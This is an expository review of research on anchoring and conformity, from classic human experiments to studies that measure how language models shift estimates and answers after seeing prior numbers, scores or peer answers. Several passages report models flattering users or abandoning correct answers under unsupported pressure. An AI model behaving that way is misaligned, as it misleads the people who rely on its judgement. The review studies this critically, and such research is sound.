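# Anchoring and conformity in language models that are shown an earlier judgement

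## Anchoring and conformity in people and in language models

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgement to shift toward a value seen beforehand. People who have just considered a high number tend to give higher estimates than people who have just considered a low one. Conformity is changing one's answer toward one that several other people have given. Psychologists studied both in people for decades before large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, came into wide use. Researchers have since repeated many of the same experiments on these models, which are now used to grade work, answer factual questions and read one another's output, often with an earlier answer in view.

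An anchor is a value or answer that a language model sees before it judges, and toward which its judgement may move. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that asks what a pelican weighs in kilograms after a sentence about a slot machine that stopped on 114. The added text could instead list five participants who all answered 40 kilograms, which is far too heavy for any pelican. The control condition is the question alone. If replies to the altered versions differ systematically from replies to the plain question, the added text has moved them.

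Whether the model moved is a separate question from whether it should have. A slot machine provides no information about pelicans, but five people might, so someone who knew nothing about birds should give their answers some weight, even when all five happen to be wrong.

### Numbers from a wheel of fortune

The anchoring experiment that most later work copies dates from 1974. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. The subjects then gave their own estimates. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel showed 10 and 45 percent when it showed 65. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) still begins from these figures.

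The wheel mattered because nobody could mistake its number for useful information. In *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, a review of the human research, Chapman and Johnson (2000) point out that subjects may otherwise assume the experimenter had a reason for mentioning a number, which would make using it fairly sensible. One experiment they describe went further and built the anchor from each subject's own telephone number before asking for the year of Attila the Hun's defeat.

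Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, turned the demonstration into a way to measure anchoring. A calibration group first estimates a set of quantities with no anchor. The experimenters take the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors. New subjects then say whether each quantity is higher or lower than the anchor, and estimate it. For the length of the Mississippi, the median estimate was 800 miles without an anchor, 300 miles after a comparison with 70 miles, and 1,500 miles after a comparison with 2,000. The shift toward the high anchor counts as anchoring even though it brought the typical answer closer to the river's actual length of about 2,350 miles.

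Expertise and effort offer little protection against anchoring. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that judges who considered a prosecutor's demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months for the same crime. A computer science student had played the prosecutor. Chapman and Johnson found two studies in which experimenters warned people not to let the anchor influence them, and the warning failed in both. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring in three of the four tests they reviewed, and reduced it only marginally in the fourth.

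Psychologists have two main explanations for anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman proposed insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, adjust in the right direction, and stop too soon. One account of why they stop is that they settle on the first value that seems acceptable, which lies at the edge of the plausible range nearest the anchor. Another is that adjusting takes effort and people run out of it. The first account does not easily explain why anchors that are already plausible have an effect. *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (Strack and Mussweiler, 1997) cites an experiment in which asking prices between $65,900 and $83,900 influenced estimates of the value of a house listed at $74,900. All of those prices were already acceptable, so people had no reason to adjust.

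Strack and Mussweiler proposed selective accessibility instead. To compare a quantity with an anchor, people imagine the quantity having that value, which brings to mind facts that fit, and those facts are still easy to recall when they make their estimate. Strack and Mussweiler tested this on 32 students with questions about the Brandenburg Gate and Cologne Cathedral. Some students compared the height of the gate with 150 or 25 metres and then estimated its height; others made the same comparison and then estimated its width. Across all the items, estimates after high and low anchors differed by 1.75 standard deviations when both questions concerned the same dimension, but by only 0.24 when the dimension changed. If the number alone caused the effect, changing the dimension should have made no difference. But the sample was small, and a similar experiment in Chapman and Johnson's review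 found a much smaller drop when the anchor came from an unrelated question. In the same set of studies, five pages of sums with large numbers raised people's later estimates of cancer rates without any comparison, while one page did not. A number can apparently influence estimates without a comparison if people have spent long enough on it, and the two explanations may each cover some of the cases.

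### Wrong answers from a unanimous group

Solomon Asch's experiments put people in the place of the number. In the version that Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, sets out in full, a student sat in a classroom with a group of peers and matched a line on one card with the line of equal length among three on another. Everyone called out an answer in turn, the student next to last. The others were Asch's accomplices. On 12 of the 18 rounds they all named the same wrong line, which was off by three quarters of an inch or more. People who did the task alone made errors on 0.7 percent of those rounds. The 123 students who faced a majority made errors on 36.8 percent of them. (The figure of about 32 percent that many later authors quote comes from Asch's first report, in 1951.)

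Individual students varied widely around the average. About a quarter never gave way, and 27 percent gave way on eight or more of the twelve rounds. Most answers, 63.2 percent, were correct in spite of the group, but only one of twenty surveyed textbooks reported this larger share, according to an article from the British Psychological Society. Asch disliked "conformity" as an explanation because he thought the word merely restated what had happened. The same caution applies to using it for language models.

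Asch also varied the group's size and unanimity. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports that students erred 3.6 percent of the time with one opponent, 13.6 percent with two and 31.8 percent with three. Adding more opponents made little difference, and fifteen caused no more errors than three. A single partner who broke the unanimity by giving the right answers cut errors to a fourth. For the 1951 experiments, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that one such partner reduced errors from about 32 percent to 5.5 percent. Even a dissenter who chose a worse line than the majority's reduced errors to 9 percent. This dissenter showed that the group could disagree, and perhaps that its members were fallible, without giving any evidence for the right answer.

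In interviews afterwards, some of those who yielded said they had concluded that the group was right and they were wrong. Others said they had not wanted to spoil the results. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, called the first motive informational influence and the second normative influence. Informational influence is an influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is an influence to meet other people's expectations, whatever one privately believes. The two usually occur together, and Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate them by varying how exposed their subjects were to the group.

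Deutsch and Gerard ran Asch's task with three opponents and 24 misleading rounds. Subjects made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the group when face to face, and 5.92 when they sat behind partitions, pressing buttons and watching lights that supposedly showed the others' choices. A third set of subjects also sat behind partitions but were promised theatre tickets if their group made the fewest mistakes, and they averaged 12.47 errors. The reward for accuracy doubled the number of errors, presumably because it made subjects feel like teammates; seven of these fifteen subjects spoke of an obligation to the others. The errors made behind partitions without a reward look informational, but some subjects had not understood that their answers were anonymous, so 5.92 is at best an upper bound on informational errors.

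The largest effect came from having subjects write their own answer on a sheet of paper before they learned the others' answers. In the face-to-face setting, this reduced errors from 7.08 to 1.67, even though the sheet was unsigned and thrown away afterwards.

### How a prompt conditions an answer

For a language model, the wheel, the classmates and the question are all text. The model takes the prompt (everything before its reply) as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation on the longer sequence until the reply is complete.

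In the control condition, the reply comes from the distribution *p*(*a* | *q*), the probability of each possible answer *a* given only the pelican question *q*. In the altered version, which adds the sentence about the slot machine, *s*, the reply comes from *p*(*a* | *s*, *q*). The calculation does not force these two distributions to be equal when *s* is irrelevant to *q*. Chat systems mark whether the developer, the user or the model wrote each part of a prompt, but they do not mark any part as irrelevant. The 114 will have no effect only if the model has learned in training that such numbers are irrelevant to such questions. Ordinary text probably gives it little practice at this, since people seldom write down a number just before an unrelated question. An instruction to ignore the number adds more text to the same sequence, which changes the probabilities again but does not remove the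 number.

Most of the models in these experiments are instruction-tuned, meaning that after learning to predict text, they were trained further to follow requests. This training is why a researcher can ask for just a number and get one. It may also teach a model to act on whatever a user writes, which is usually what the user wants.

The model samples its reply from the distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The temperature setting controls how much they vary; near zero, the model almost always gives its most probable continuation. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) make use of this variation by asking each question a hundred times in fresh conversations and counting the answers. Psychologists need a separate group of people for each condition, because someone who has seen the wheel stop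 on 65 cannot then be tested as if they had not. A model keeps nothing from one fresh conversation to the next, so it can serve as its own control group.

It is uncertain how much of the human theory applies to language models. Insufficient adjustment describes a series of steps, and a model that replies with a single number writes none down. Selective accessibility has a closer counterpart, since text in the prompt makes related text more probable, and Huang and colleagues offer it as a partial analogy. Normative influence is harder to transfer because a model does not have to face the group again afterwards. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou keep Deutsch and Gerard's two terms as labels for two kinds of question, and they state that they do not claim a model feels social pressure.

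### Four kinds of supplied judgement

How a model should treat a judgement it is shown depends on where the judgement came from, and experiments on language models use judgements from four kinds of source.

A stray number is a number that nobody has offered as an answer to the question. The slot machine's 114 is an example. Another is the anchor in a two-step question of the type Jacowitz and Kahneman used. Huang and colleagues, for instance, ask how many fjords Norway has and whether the number is higher or lower than 2,500. The 2,500 is a less clear example than the 114, because a reader could suppose that whoever wrote the question had a reason to choose it.

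An earlier verdict is a score or label that a previous judge gave to the same item the model now has to assess. LLM judges, which are language models that score or classify texts, receive one when a revised draft comes back for a second look and the old score is still in the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues reproduced this situation with a short block of text that gives an attempt number and a prior score. They drew the scores at random from below the pass mark, so the scores held no information about the text. The prompt did not reveal this, so the score would have looked like another judge's opinion to a model that had only the prompt to go on.

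A single earlier answer can come from a user who says that a pelican surely weighs 40 kilograms, or from the model itself, when its first reply stays in the conversation and the question comes up again. The second case resembles Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, in which people who had written their answers on a sheet of paper tended to stick to them.

A majority in these experiments is several participants who give the same answer, and the researchers usually invent them. Soffer and colleagues list seven, and Rajasekaran and Vasileiou list up to ten. Several people who agree are better evidence than one if they reached the answer separately. Many of Asch's students suspected that the others were "sheep" following the first to speak, but went along anyway. A prompt that lists five identical answers seldom lets a model check whether they were reached separately.

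Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to believe or want to hear, overlaps with the effects of a single earlier answer and of a majority. The overlap is greatest when the user supplies the answer. A model that switches to the user's answer of 40 kilograms may be deferring to the user's wishes or treating the answer as evidence, and the switch looks the same either way. Sticking to its own first answer isn't sycophantic, because there is no one to please, but dropping a correct first answer because the user objects is a standard case of sycophancy. The term fits only loosely when the majority are strangers, since the user has expressed no view. It applies if the model treats the list of answers as a hint about what the user hopes to hear, but a change of answer alone doesn't show whether it did.

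## Measuring the pull and deciding when it is a mistake

Changes of answer are easy to count, and most experiments on language models count them with one of five measures. Each measure can overstate or understate a model's susceptibility. The measures also do not show whether the model was wrong to change its answer.

### Numerical estimates

The anchoring index, which Jacowitz and Kahneman devised for people, compares answers after a high anchor with answers after a low one:

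anchoring index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose a model's median estimate of the number of fjords in Norway is 900 after an anchor of 500 and 1,500 after an anchor of 2,500. The estimates differ by 600 and the anchors by 2,000, so the index is 600 ÷ 2,000, or 0.3. The human estimates for the Mississippi give an index of (1,500 − 300) ÷ (2,000 − 70), or 0.62.

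Huang and colleagues collect 100 answers per anchor and drop the highest and lowest 15 percent. They count a question as anchored if the two sets of answers differ significantly and the index is above 0.4, roughly the bottom of the usual human range. The fjord example would not count, although its two estimates differ by 600 fjords. Because Huang and colleagues take the absolute value of the index, a model that answered 1,500 after the low anchor and 900 after the high one would also score 0.3, even though its answers moved in the wrong direction.

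The formula has no control condition, so the index cannot show which anchor had the effect. If the model's median answer without an anchor is 900, the whole effect came from the high anchor. The index also shrinks when researchers choose an extreme anchor. Anchors of 500 and 250,000 with median answers of 900 and 15,000 give an index of only 0.06, even though the second median is almost seventeen times the first. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) takes the logarithms of the anchors and answers first, so that the index compares ratios. This version gives 0.45 for the extreme anchors and 0.32 for the original pair.

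For stray numbers, such as the 114 on the slot machine, Huang and colleagues use a single anchor and a control condition. They pair 100 answers given with the number with 100 given without it, and average the relative differences:

relative error = mean of |answer with anchor − answer without anchor| ÷ answer without anchor

A model that answers 8 kilograms for a pelican's weight without the slot machine and 10 kilograms with it has a relative error of 0.25. The absolute value causes more trouble here, because every difference between two answers adds to the total, whatever its direction or cause. A model might be unaffected by the slot machine but unsure about pelicans, answering 5 kilograms half the time and 10 kilograms the other half. A quarter of the pairs will then go from 5 to 10, an error of 1. Another quarter will go from 10 to 5, an error of 0.5, and the rest will match. The average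 is 0.375, well above the 0.2 that Huang and colleagues require to count a question as anchored.

They also require a significant difference between the two sets of answers, which should keep most pure noise out of their count of anchored questions. Noise can still affect the average relative error, which is 0.62 for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open-weight model, and 0.11 for GPT-4o. If small models give more erratic answers, as seems likely, some of that gap reflects instability rather than anchoring. Comparing two batches of control answers would show how much.

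### Choices between fixed answers

When a model chooses from a list, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou measure the conformity shift, the share of trials in which the model picks the others' answer after seeing it, minus the share in which it picks that answer when answering alone. If a model picks B in 20 of 100 trials alone and in 65 of 100 after five participants have picked B, the shift is 45 percentage points. The starting share limits the size of the shift, since a model that already picks B 45 percent of the time can shift by 55 points at most. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also test each shift against sampling variation, because even if the true share is 20 percent in both conditions, two batches of 100 trials will differ by 11 points or more roughly one time in twenty.

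The conformity shift covers only the answer that the others gave. Total variation distance covers the whole list:

total variation distance = ½ × sum over all answers of |probability with anchor − probability without anchor|

If A, B and C start at 60, 30 and 10 percent and end at 40, 50 and 10, the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0), or 0.2. It would also be 0.2 if the same 20 points had gone to C, which nobody had suggested. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou report both measures. The two nearly always agree in their study because two of the four options fitted the sentence badly, and the models chose them in only 583 of 197,976 trials.

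Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, avoid sampling noise by reading the probabilities of nine fixed answers to each question directly from the model. For Mahatma Gandhi's age at death, the answers run from 64 to 79, and the anchor, the number a slot machine stops on, is either 64 or 79. The fixed list introduces distortions. It leaves out estimates such as 85, and it includes both anchors, so a tendency to repeat a number from the prompt would look like a revised estimate. Moving probability from 78 to 79 also adds as much to the measured distance between distributions as moving it from 64 to 79.

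Owusu and Feldman acknowledge that the measure depends on the list, and check whether the average answer moved toward the anchor. It did so at least 92 percent of the time in base models, which have learned only to predict text. In instruction-tuned models with a low anchor, the figure was between 50 and 64 percent, little better than chance, so a large distance in those cases is weak evidence of anchoring.

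The fifth measure is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. If a model gets 80 questions right and 20 of those answers become wrong after it sees what others said, the share is 25 percent. This share doesn't measure how much the model's probabilities changed. A fall from 51 to 49 percent in the probability of the right answer can count as a change to a wrong answer, while a fall from 99 to 51 percent does not. The share is also unreliable when researchers sample each answer only once. A model that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time and answers again independently in the second round will turn 30 percent of its right answers into wrong ones, even if the other answers have no influence on it.

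### Flips that need no other people

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, remove the sampling problem by always taking the model's most probable answer, then measure how often right answers turn wrong for other reasons. Across six small open-weight models, a plain request to double-check flipped 10.3 percent of right answers, and six neutral reminders to read carefully flipped 19.7 percent. Six lines asserting a wrong answer, with no speaker named, flipped 66.5 percent. When a panel of experts asserted the same answer, the figure was 79.4 percent. A study that reported only the last figure would attribute to the experts many flips that would have happened without them. Hu and Qu recommend reporting the flip rates for a plain repeat of the question, for an assertion with no speaker, and for an assertion with a speaker, along with the difference the speaker makes.

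Even this may not be enough, because in their results 25.7 percent of initially right answers still turned wrong when the six lines asserted the right answer. Agreement with the inserted text cannot explain those flips, so some of the 66.5 percent may also come from instability that any inserted block of answers would cause.

Famous experiments raise a further problem because models' training data includes descriptions of them. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave models Asch's line task after five scripted participants had all named the same wrong line. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b never followed them when the prompt described a routine group task, but did so in 83.3 percent of trials when the prompt announced a replication of Asch's experiment. Two Llama models hardly conformed in either version. The high figure may measure gpt-oss-120b's knowledge of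 how subjects in that experiment are supposed to behave.

### How far a sound judge should move

Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for whether a change of answer was justified. The odds on answer A over answer B after seeing some evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if A is right divided by its probability if B is right.

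Suppose a judge is 70 percent confident in A and the only alternative is B, so the odds on A are 7 to 3. A peer who is right 60 percent of the time then says B. The peer would say B with probability 0.4 if A is right and 0.6 if B is right, so the likelihood ratio is 2/3. One such peer lowers the judge's confidence in A to 61 percent, and a second, if independent of the first, lowers it to 51. A third lowers it to 41 percent, and the judge should switch. After five independent peers who all say B, the odds are 7/3 × (2/3)⁵, which leaves A with about 23.5 percent, so it would be a mistake to keep the original answer.

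If the five peers copied their answer from one source, they count as a single peer. The judge still has 61 percent confidence in A and should stay with it.

Real advisers usually fall between these extremes, especially when they are language models with similar training. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a standard formula for normally distributed errors: *k* reports whose errors have correlation *ρ* are worth *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] independent reports. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), ten LLM judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had a correlation of 0.39 and were worth 2.2. If the five peers' errors in the example were as correlated as those nine judges' errors, the peers would be worth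 roughly two independent peers. That would leave A at about 51 percent, so neither switching nor staying would be much of a mistake.

Models can give repeated reports too much weight or too little. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) reports that two locally run LLM judges accepted more false claims as the number of reports rose, even with a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro did take the note into account. Shao and colleagues found the opposite error when they told models to count each source once. Some of their test cases contained several reports with the same source label but independent errors, so each report added evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 of these cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probabilities.

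Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong answers. Kawada and Kellis (2026) give the general rule in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*: a source's mistakes are spread over the remaining options. With four options and evenly spread mistakes, a peer who is right 60 percent of the time gives any particular wrong answer only 13 percent of the time. One vote for B then favours B over A by 4.5 to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1 when there are two options. If the judge starts with 70 percent on A and 10 percent on each of the others, two independent votes for B bring A to 24 percent and B to 69 percent. The votes are weaker evidence if B is a tempting error that many people make.

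In Soffer and colleagues' conformity experiments, the prompt lists seven participants who all choose the same wrong letter out of four. If the participants were independent and 60 percent accurate, with evenly spread mistakes, even a judge who was 99.9 percent sure of a different answer should switch. But the prompt does not give their accuracy, and a sound judge might take seven identical wrong answers to an easy question as a sign that something was wrong with the participants. Without a stated accuracy, there is no single correct amount of movement to compare the model with.

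In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London (2025) asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then showed it another model's answer with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100 percent. They compared the change in the first model's confidence with the change that Bayes' rule requires. When Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, could not see its own first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far as it should have. If a judge is 70 percent confident in answer A, one disagreeing peer with 60 percent accuracy justifies a drop of 9 points. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave the judge's confidence in A at 46 percent and cause a switch that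 the evidence did not support.

### Random numbers, disguised random numbers and real opinions

Experiments differ in how their prompts describe the anchor, which determines what a shift in the model's answer can show. The clearest test of bias uses an anchor that the prompt describes as random. A random number is equally likely whatever the true answer is, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and a sound judge would not change its estimate. Any systematic shift toward it is a mistake, provided the description is clear and the model has no reason to doubt it. The slot machine roughly meets this standard, but the 2,500 in the fjord question does not.

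Jhang attributes the same numbers to either an unrelated random-number generator or a reliable reference source. Each number, or anchor, is the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5. The anchoring index for the reliable source minus the index for the random generator gives a measure of source selectivity. A model with an index of 0.5 for reliable numbers and 0.1 for random ones scores 0.4, as a sensible judge with little knowledge of its own might. A score near zero is harder to interpret, because the model may follow both numbers equally, or it may know the true value and have good reason to disregard both.

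Hu and Qu made a similar comparison with answers instead of numbers. In two of their models, six unattributed lines stating a wrong answer flipped 97 percent of right answers. Describing the same lines as coming from an unrelated random string reduced this to 52 percent. The models evidently used the description to some extent, but most of the remaining flips look like plain errors, since a random string is not evidence for any answer.

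In other experiments, the anchor is random but the prompt presents it as genuine. Examples are the earlier scores in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment and the advice in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, which was attributed to a second model that did not exist. Since the prompt hides this, a sound judge would move somewhat towards the anchor. This design shows how much the final answer depends on the earlier one, which matters to anyone who wants an independent second opinion, but it does not show that the model reasoned badly. Researchers can tell whether the model moved too far only if the prompt also states how accurate the source is.

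When a model has no information about a quantity besides the anchor, it is especially unclear whether following the anchor is a mistake. Bose found strong anchoring on invented quantities, but points out that this is equally consistent with rational use of the only signal available.

When an opinion carries real information, it can be a mistake for the model not to adjust its answer. Researchers can check this by comparing the model's accuracy with and without the opinion, or by comparing its stated probabilities with the exact ones, as Shao and colleagues do. The result holds only for advisers of the quality tested, because a model that improves by following every adviser will do worse when the advisers are bad.

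### Right advice as well as wrong

Many conformity experiments score only cases in which the majority is wrong, as in Asch's critical rounds, so they cannot distinguish good updating from blind agreement. In the example with five independent peers, the judge who switches to B is right 76.5 percent of the time. Showing the judge only wrong majorities selects the other 23.5 percent of cases, in which the same sound policy always fails. On those cases, a model that copied any majority would get the same score as this judge, and a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score.

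Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested how peers' answers mislead and correct models. Four open-weight models answered 2,500 questions, saw the answers of six invented peers, and answered again. Harmful revision is the share of right answers that become wrong, and beneficial revision is the share of wrong answers that become right. Compared with mixed peers, six wrong peers raised harmful revision from 15.6 to 62.9 percent, while six right peers raised beneficial revision only from 32.7 to 51.5 percent. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct, but caution that the questions a model first got wrong are probably harder than the ones it got right.

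The comparison condition weakens this conclusion further. Three of the six mixed peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer already had the most support. This probably reduced harmful revision and increased beneficial revision in the baseline itself. Hu and Qu drew on the same pool of questions and tested the same four models plus two smaller ones, but they also measured revision after a plain request to double-check. Compared with that request, six named peers raised harmful revision from 10.3 to 66.8 percent when they were wrong, and beneficial revision from 7.6 to 63.4 percent when they were right. These increases are almost equal, which suggests that much of the asymmetry comes from the baseline, although the procedures also differed. Hu and Qu's wrong peers backed the model's most probable wrong answer, while Qu and colleagues'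 backed a random one.

A model that follows right and wrong majorities equally often may be copying, or it may have no way to tell them apart, because the peers in these prompts give no reasons. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) therefore varies how well the suggested answer is supported. When a model's first answer is right, a user suggests a wrong one and asks whether the model is sure, which measures the rate of unsupported yielding. When the first answer is wrong, the model receives a reference note with evidence for the right one, which measures the rate of rational updating.

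Training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure reduced yielding on one fact-checking dataset by 32.9 points, but it also reduced rational updating by about 50 points. Measuring yielding alone would have missed the second effect. However, no model with a right answer receives a misleading note in this design, so a model that trusted anything resembling a reference would do well on both measures.

Kawada and Kellis avoid much of the uncertainty about what a model should believe by asking the model to judge candidate answers itself. They measure how often it adopts right and wrong candidates, and in separate trials they ask it to check the same candidates. Some of the tasks are logic problems in which a wrong candidate breaks a stated rule, so the reliability of its source is irrelevant. On these problems, models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the wrong candidates that they had correctly rejected when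 asked only to check them.

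## How a number in the prompt shifts an estimate

Researchers typically introduce a number before an estimate in one of two ways. They either ask the model first whether the quantity is higher or lower than the number, or put the number in an unrelated sentence just before the question. Huang and colleagues built a set of test questions called SynAnchors that covers both methods, and tried it on 11 models. Between 22 and 61 percent of the questions produced anchoring, depending on the model. Later experiments suggest that anchoring depends heavily on whether the model already knows the answer. But a lack of knowledge does not explain why a model would use a number that the prompt describes as random.

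### The two procedures step by step

Every SynAnchors conversation begins with the same system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's first message. It calls for short answers and includes the line "You cannot refuse to answer, at least answer with your estimation." This keeps the data complete but rules out "I don't know", which would be the best reply to some of the questions. A model with no other basis for an estimate must still give a number, and it can use the anchor in the prompt.

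In the two-step procedure, the user first asks how many fjords there are in Norway and whether the number is higher or lower than 2,500, and tells the model to reply with only "Higher" or "Lower". The user then repeats the question without the 2,500, and the model gives its estimate. The model receives the whole conversation each time, so when it gives the estimate, its input includes both the anchor and its own one-word reply. An estimate of 3,000 would contradict a reply of "Lower". The procedure therefore measures the combined effect of the number and the reply.

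The slot-machine procedure needs only one message. The model makes no comparison, so it has no earlier reply to be consistent with.

Huang and colleagues usually collected 100 answers per condition, but collected only 30 from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on the two-step questions because the model was expensive. They used a small language model to extract the number from each reply, and excluded a question for a given model if too few of its replies contained a usable number.

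The 60 two-step questions cover both facts and everyday decisions, and the 40 slot-machine questions mostly concern measurable facts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote candidate questions in the style of a few human examples. People then filtered them and looked up the true values. They wanted questions whose answers common models would not know, and tested for this. They also aimed for questions and anchors that would bring out the effect. Because the questions were chosen partly to produce anchoring, the resulting percentages are probably higher than they would be on ordinary questions.

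### Results on SynAnchors

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, had already found widespread anchoring in models of the GPT-4 generation when they were given hints phrased as facts or expert opinions. Some of the shift in estimates may have been sensible, because an expert's opinion is a good reason to revise one. The slot-machine questions in SynAnchors come closer to isolating the effect of a number that carries no information.

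The highest figure in the range, 61 percent, is for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model that often failed to follow the instructions. The percentages that Huang and colleagues report for it add up only if two of the 60 two-step questions and 36 of the 40 slot-machine questions yielded enough usable answers, so the 61 percent comes almost entirely from slot-machine questions. By the same arithmetic, two other small models, Phi-3.5-mini and Falcon3 7B, each have results for fewer than half of the two-step questions.

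Results are easier to compare for the seven models that gave usable answers to at least 54 of the 60 two-step questions. These models were anchored on 32 to 63 percent of the two-step questions and 5 to 35 percent of the slot-machine questions, and each had a lower share on the slot-machine questions. GPT-4o, for example, was anchored on 22 of 60 two-step questions and 5 of 39 slot-machine questions. Huang and colleagues expected less anchoring from the slot machine because it has nothing to do with the question. The comparison is loose because the two procedures use different measures, thresholds and questions, and GPT-4o may know more about the topics in one set of questions than in the other.

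The comparison with people is also approximate. Huang and colleagues put the usual human anchoring index at 0.4 to 0.6. Five of the 11 models, including the largest ones, have an average index below that range: DeepSeek-R1 (0.28), Qwen3-235B (0.32), GPT-4o (0.34), Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B (both 0.39). Four are within it, and two are just above it at 0.61 and 0.62. But the human figures come from different questions and anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman based their anchors on people's unanchored estimates, while the SynAnchors anchors were not based on what each model would have answered without one.

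Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, made a similar comparison with six small and mostly older open-weight models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. He calculated each model's expected estimate, the average of the possible answers weighted by their probabilities, after high and low anchors. The median shift across models was 7.17 percentage points, compared with a gap of 20 points in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment. Valencia-Clavijo warns against using these figures to compare how susceptible models and people are, because the human figure comes from a single question and the models' figure combines many. Most shifts went toward the anchor, but Llama 2 7B's estimates occasionally moved away from it.

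Very different behaviour can also produce the same average index. GPT-4o's 0.34 on the two-step questions could come from moderate shifts on most of them, or from an index of about 0.93 on the 37 percent that count as anchored and zero on the rest. In the second case, the model would nearly copy the anchor on some questions and ignore it on others. The obvious explanation would be that it knows some of the answers and not others.

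### Known facts and invented quantities

Bose tested this on gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight OpenAI model that followed Asch's false majority when the prompt named the experiment. Half of the anchoring questions were about general-knowledge quantities. The other half had the same structure but were about invented things, such as fictional commodities, so the model could not have learned the answers.

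On the general-knowledge questions, the median anchoring index was exactly zero. The model gave the answer it had learned, whatever the anchor was. On the invented quantities, the median index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model roughly repeated the anchor.

Bose repeated both sets of questions in six versions of the prompt, with 150 to 160 usable answers in each. The prompt either announced a study of anchoring bias or presented the questions as routine estimation. It also described the model as agreeable, as sceptical and independent-minded, or not at all. The index stayed at zero in every version for one set of questions. For the other set, on invented quantities, announcing the study raised the index slightly, from 0.95 to 1.01, when the prompt gave no personality. The sceptical description lowered it from 0.95 to 0.90 in the routine version. Recognising a famous experiment seems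 to have had little effect here, unlike in the same model's results on Asch's task.

A median of zero is consistent with anchoring on a minority of questions. The invented quantities also included exceptions, since on 3 to 4 percent of them the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger. This suggests that the model had some prior even for quantities that do not exist.

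Bose cites Pagliaro (2026), who tested 11 biases in eight models and also found only weak anchoring on factual quantities. For most of the biases, the exact wording of the prompt added more uncertainty than random variation between answers did, which is a reason for caution about results across the field.

Bose concludes that the model lacks the middle range found in people, who know a little about a quantity and move part of the way toward the anchor. The human benchmark in the study is an index of about 0.49. But the model either knew the answer to a question or could not have known it, so the experiment could not have shown a middle range. Bose says that testing for one would require questions about which the model has varying degrees of knowledge, and had not yet run any.

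### What partial knowledge should do

There is a standard rule for combining two independent estimates with normally distributed errors, and it gives an idea of what such an experiment should find. Let *u* be the uncertainty of the judge's own estimate and *s* the likely error of the source that supplied the anchor, both as standard deviations. The best combined estimate is then a weighted average:

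combined estimate = *w* × anchor + (1 − *w*) × own estimate, where *w* = *u*² ÷ (*u*² + *s*²)

Suppose a judge's own estimate for the fjords is 1,200, with an uncertainty of 500, and the anchor's source has a likely error of 500 too. The weight *w* is then 0.5. An anchor of 2,500 gives a combined estimate of 1,850, and an anchor of 500 gives 850. The estimates differ by 1,000 and the anchors by 2,000, so the anchoring index is 0.5, the same as the weight. The two are equal in general, because the judge's own estimate cancels out when one combined estimate is subtracted from the other.

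Both of Bose's extremes follow from the rule. A judge who knows the answer has a *u* of zero and an index of zero, while one who knows nothing has a very large *u* and an index that approaches 1. Someone whose own guess is about as reliable as the source should have an index near 0.5, which happens to be close to the human benchmark. None of these judges is making a mistake, provided the anchor comes from a source with the assumed accuracy.

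A judge who knows little can be justified in following a plausible number. For a random number, *s* is in effect infinite, so the weight is zero however little the judge knows. Bose's questions do not separate these cases, because the prompts did not state that the anchor was random.

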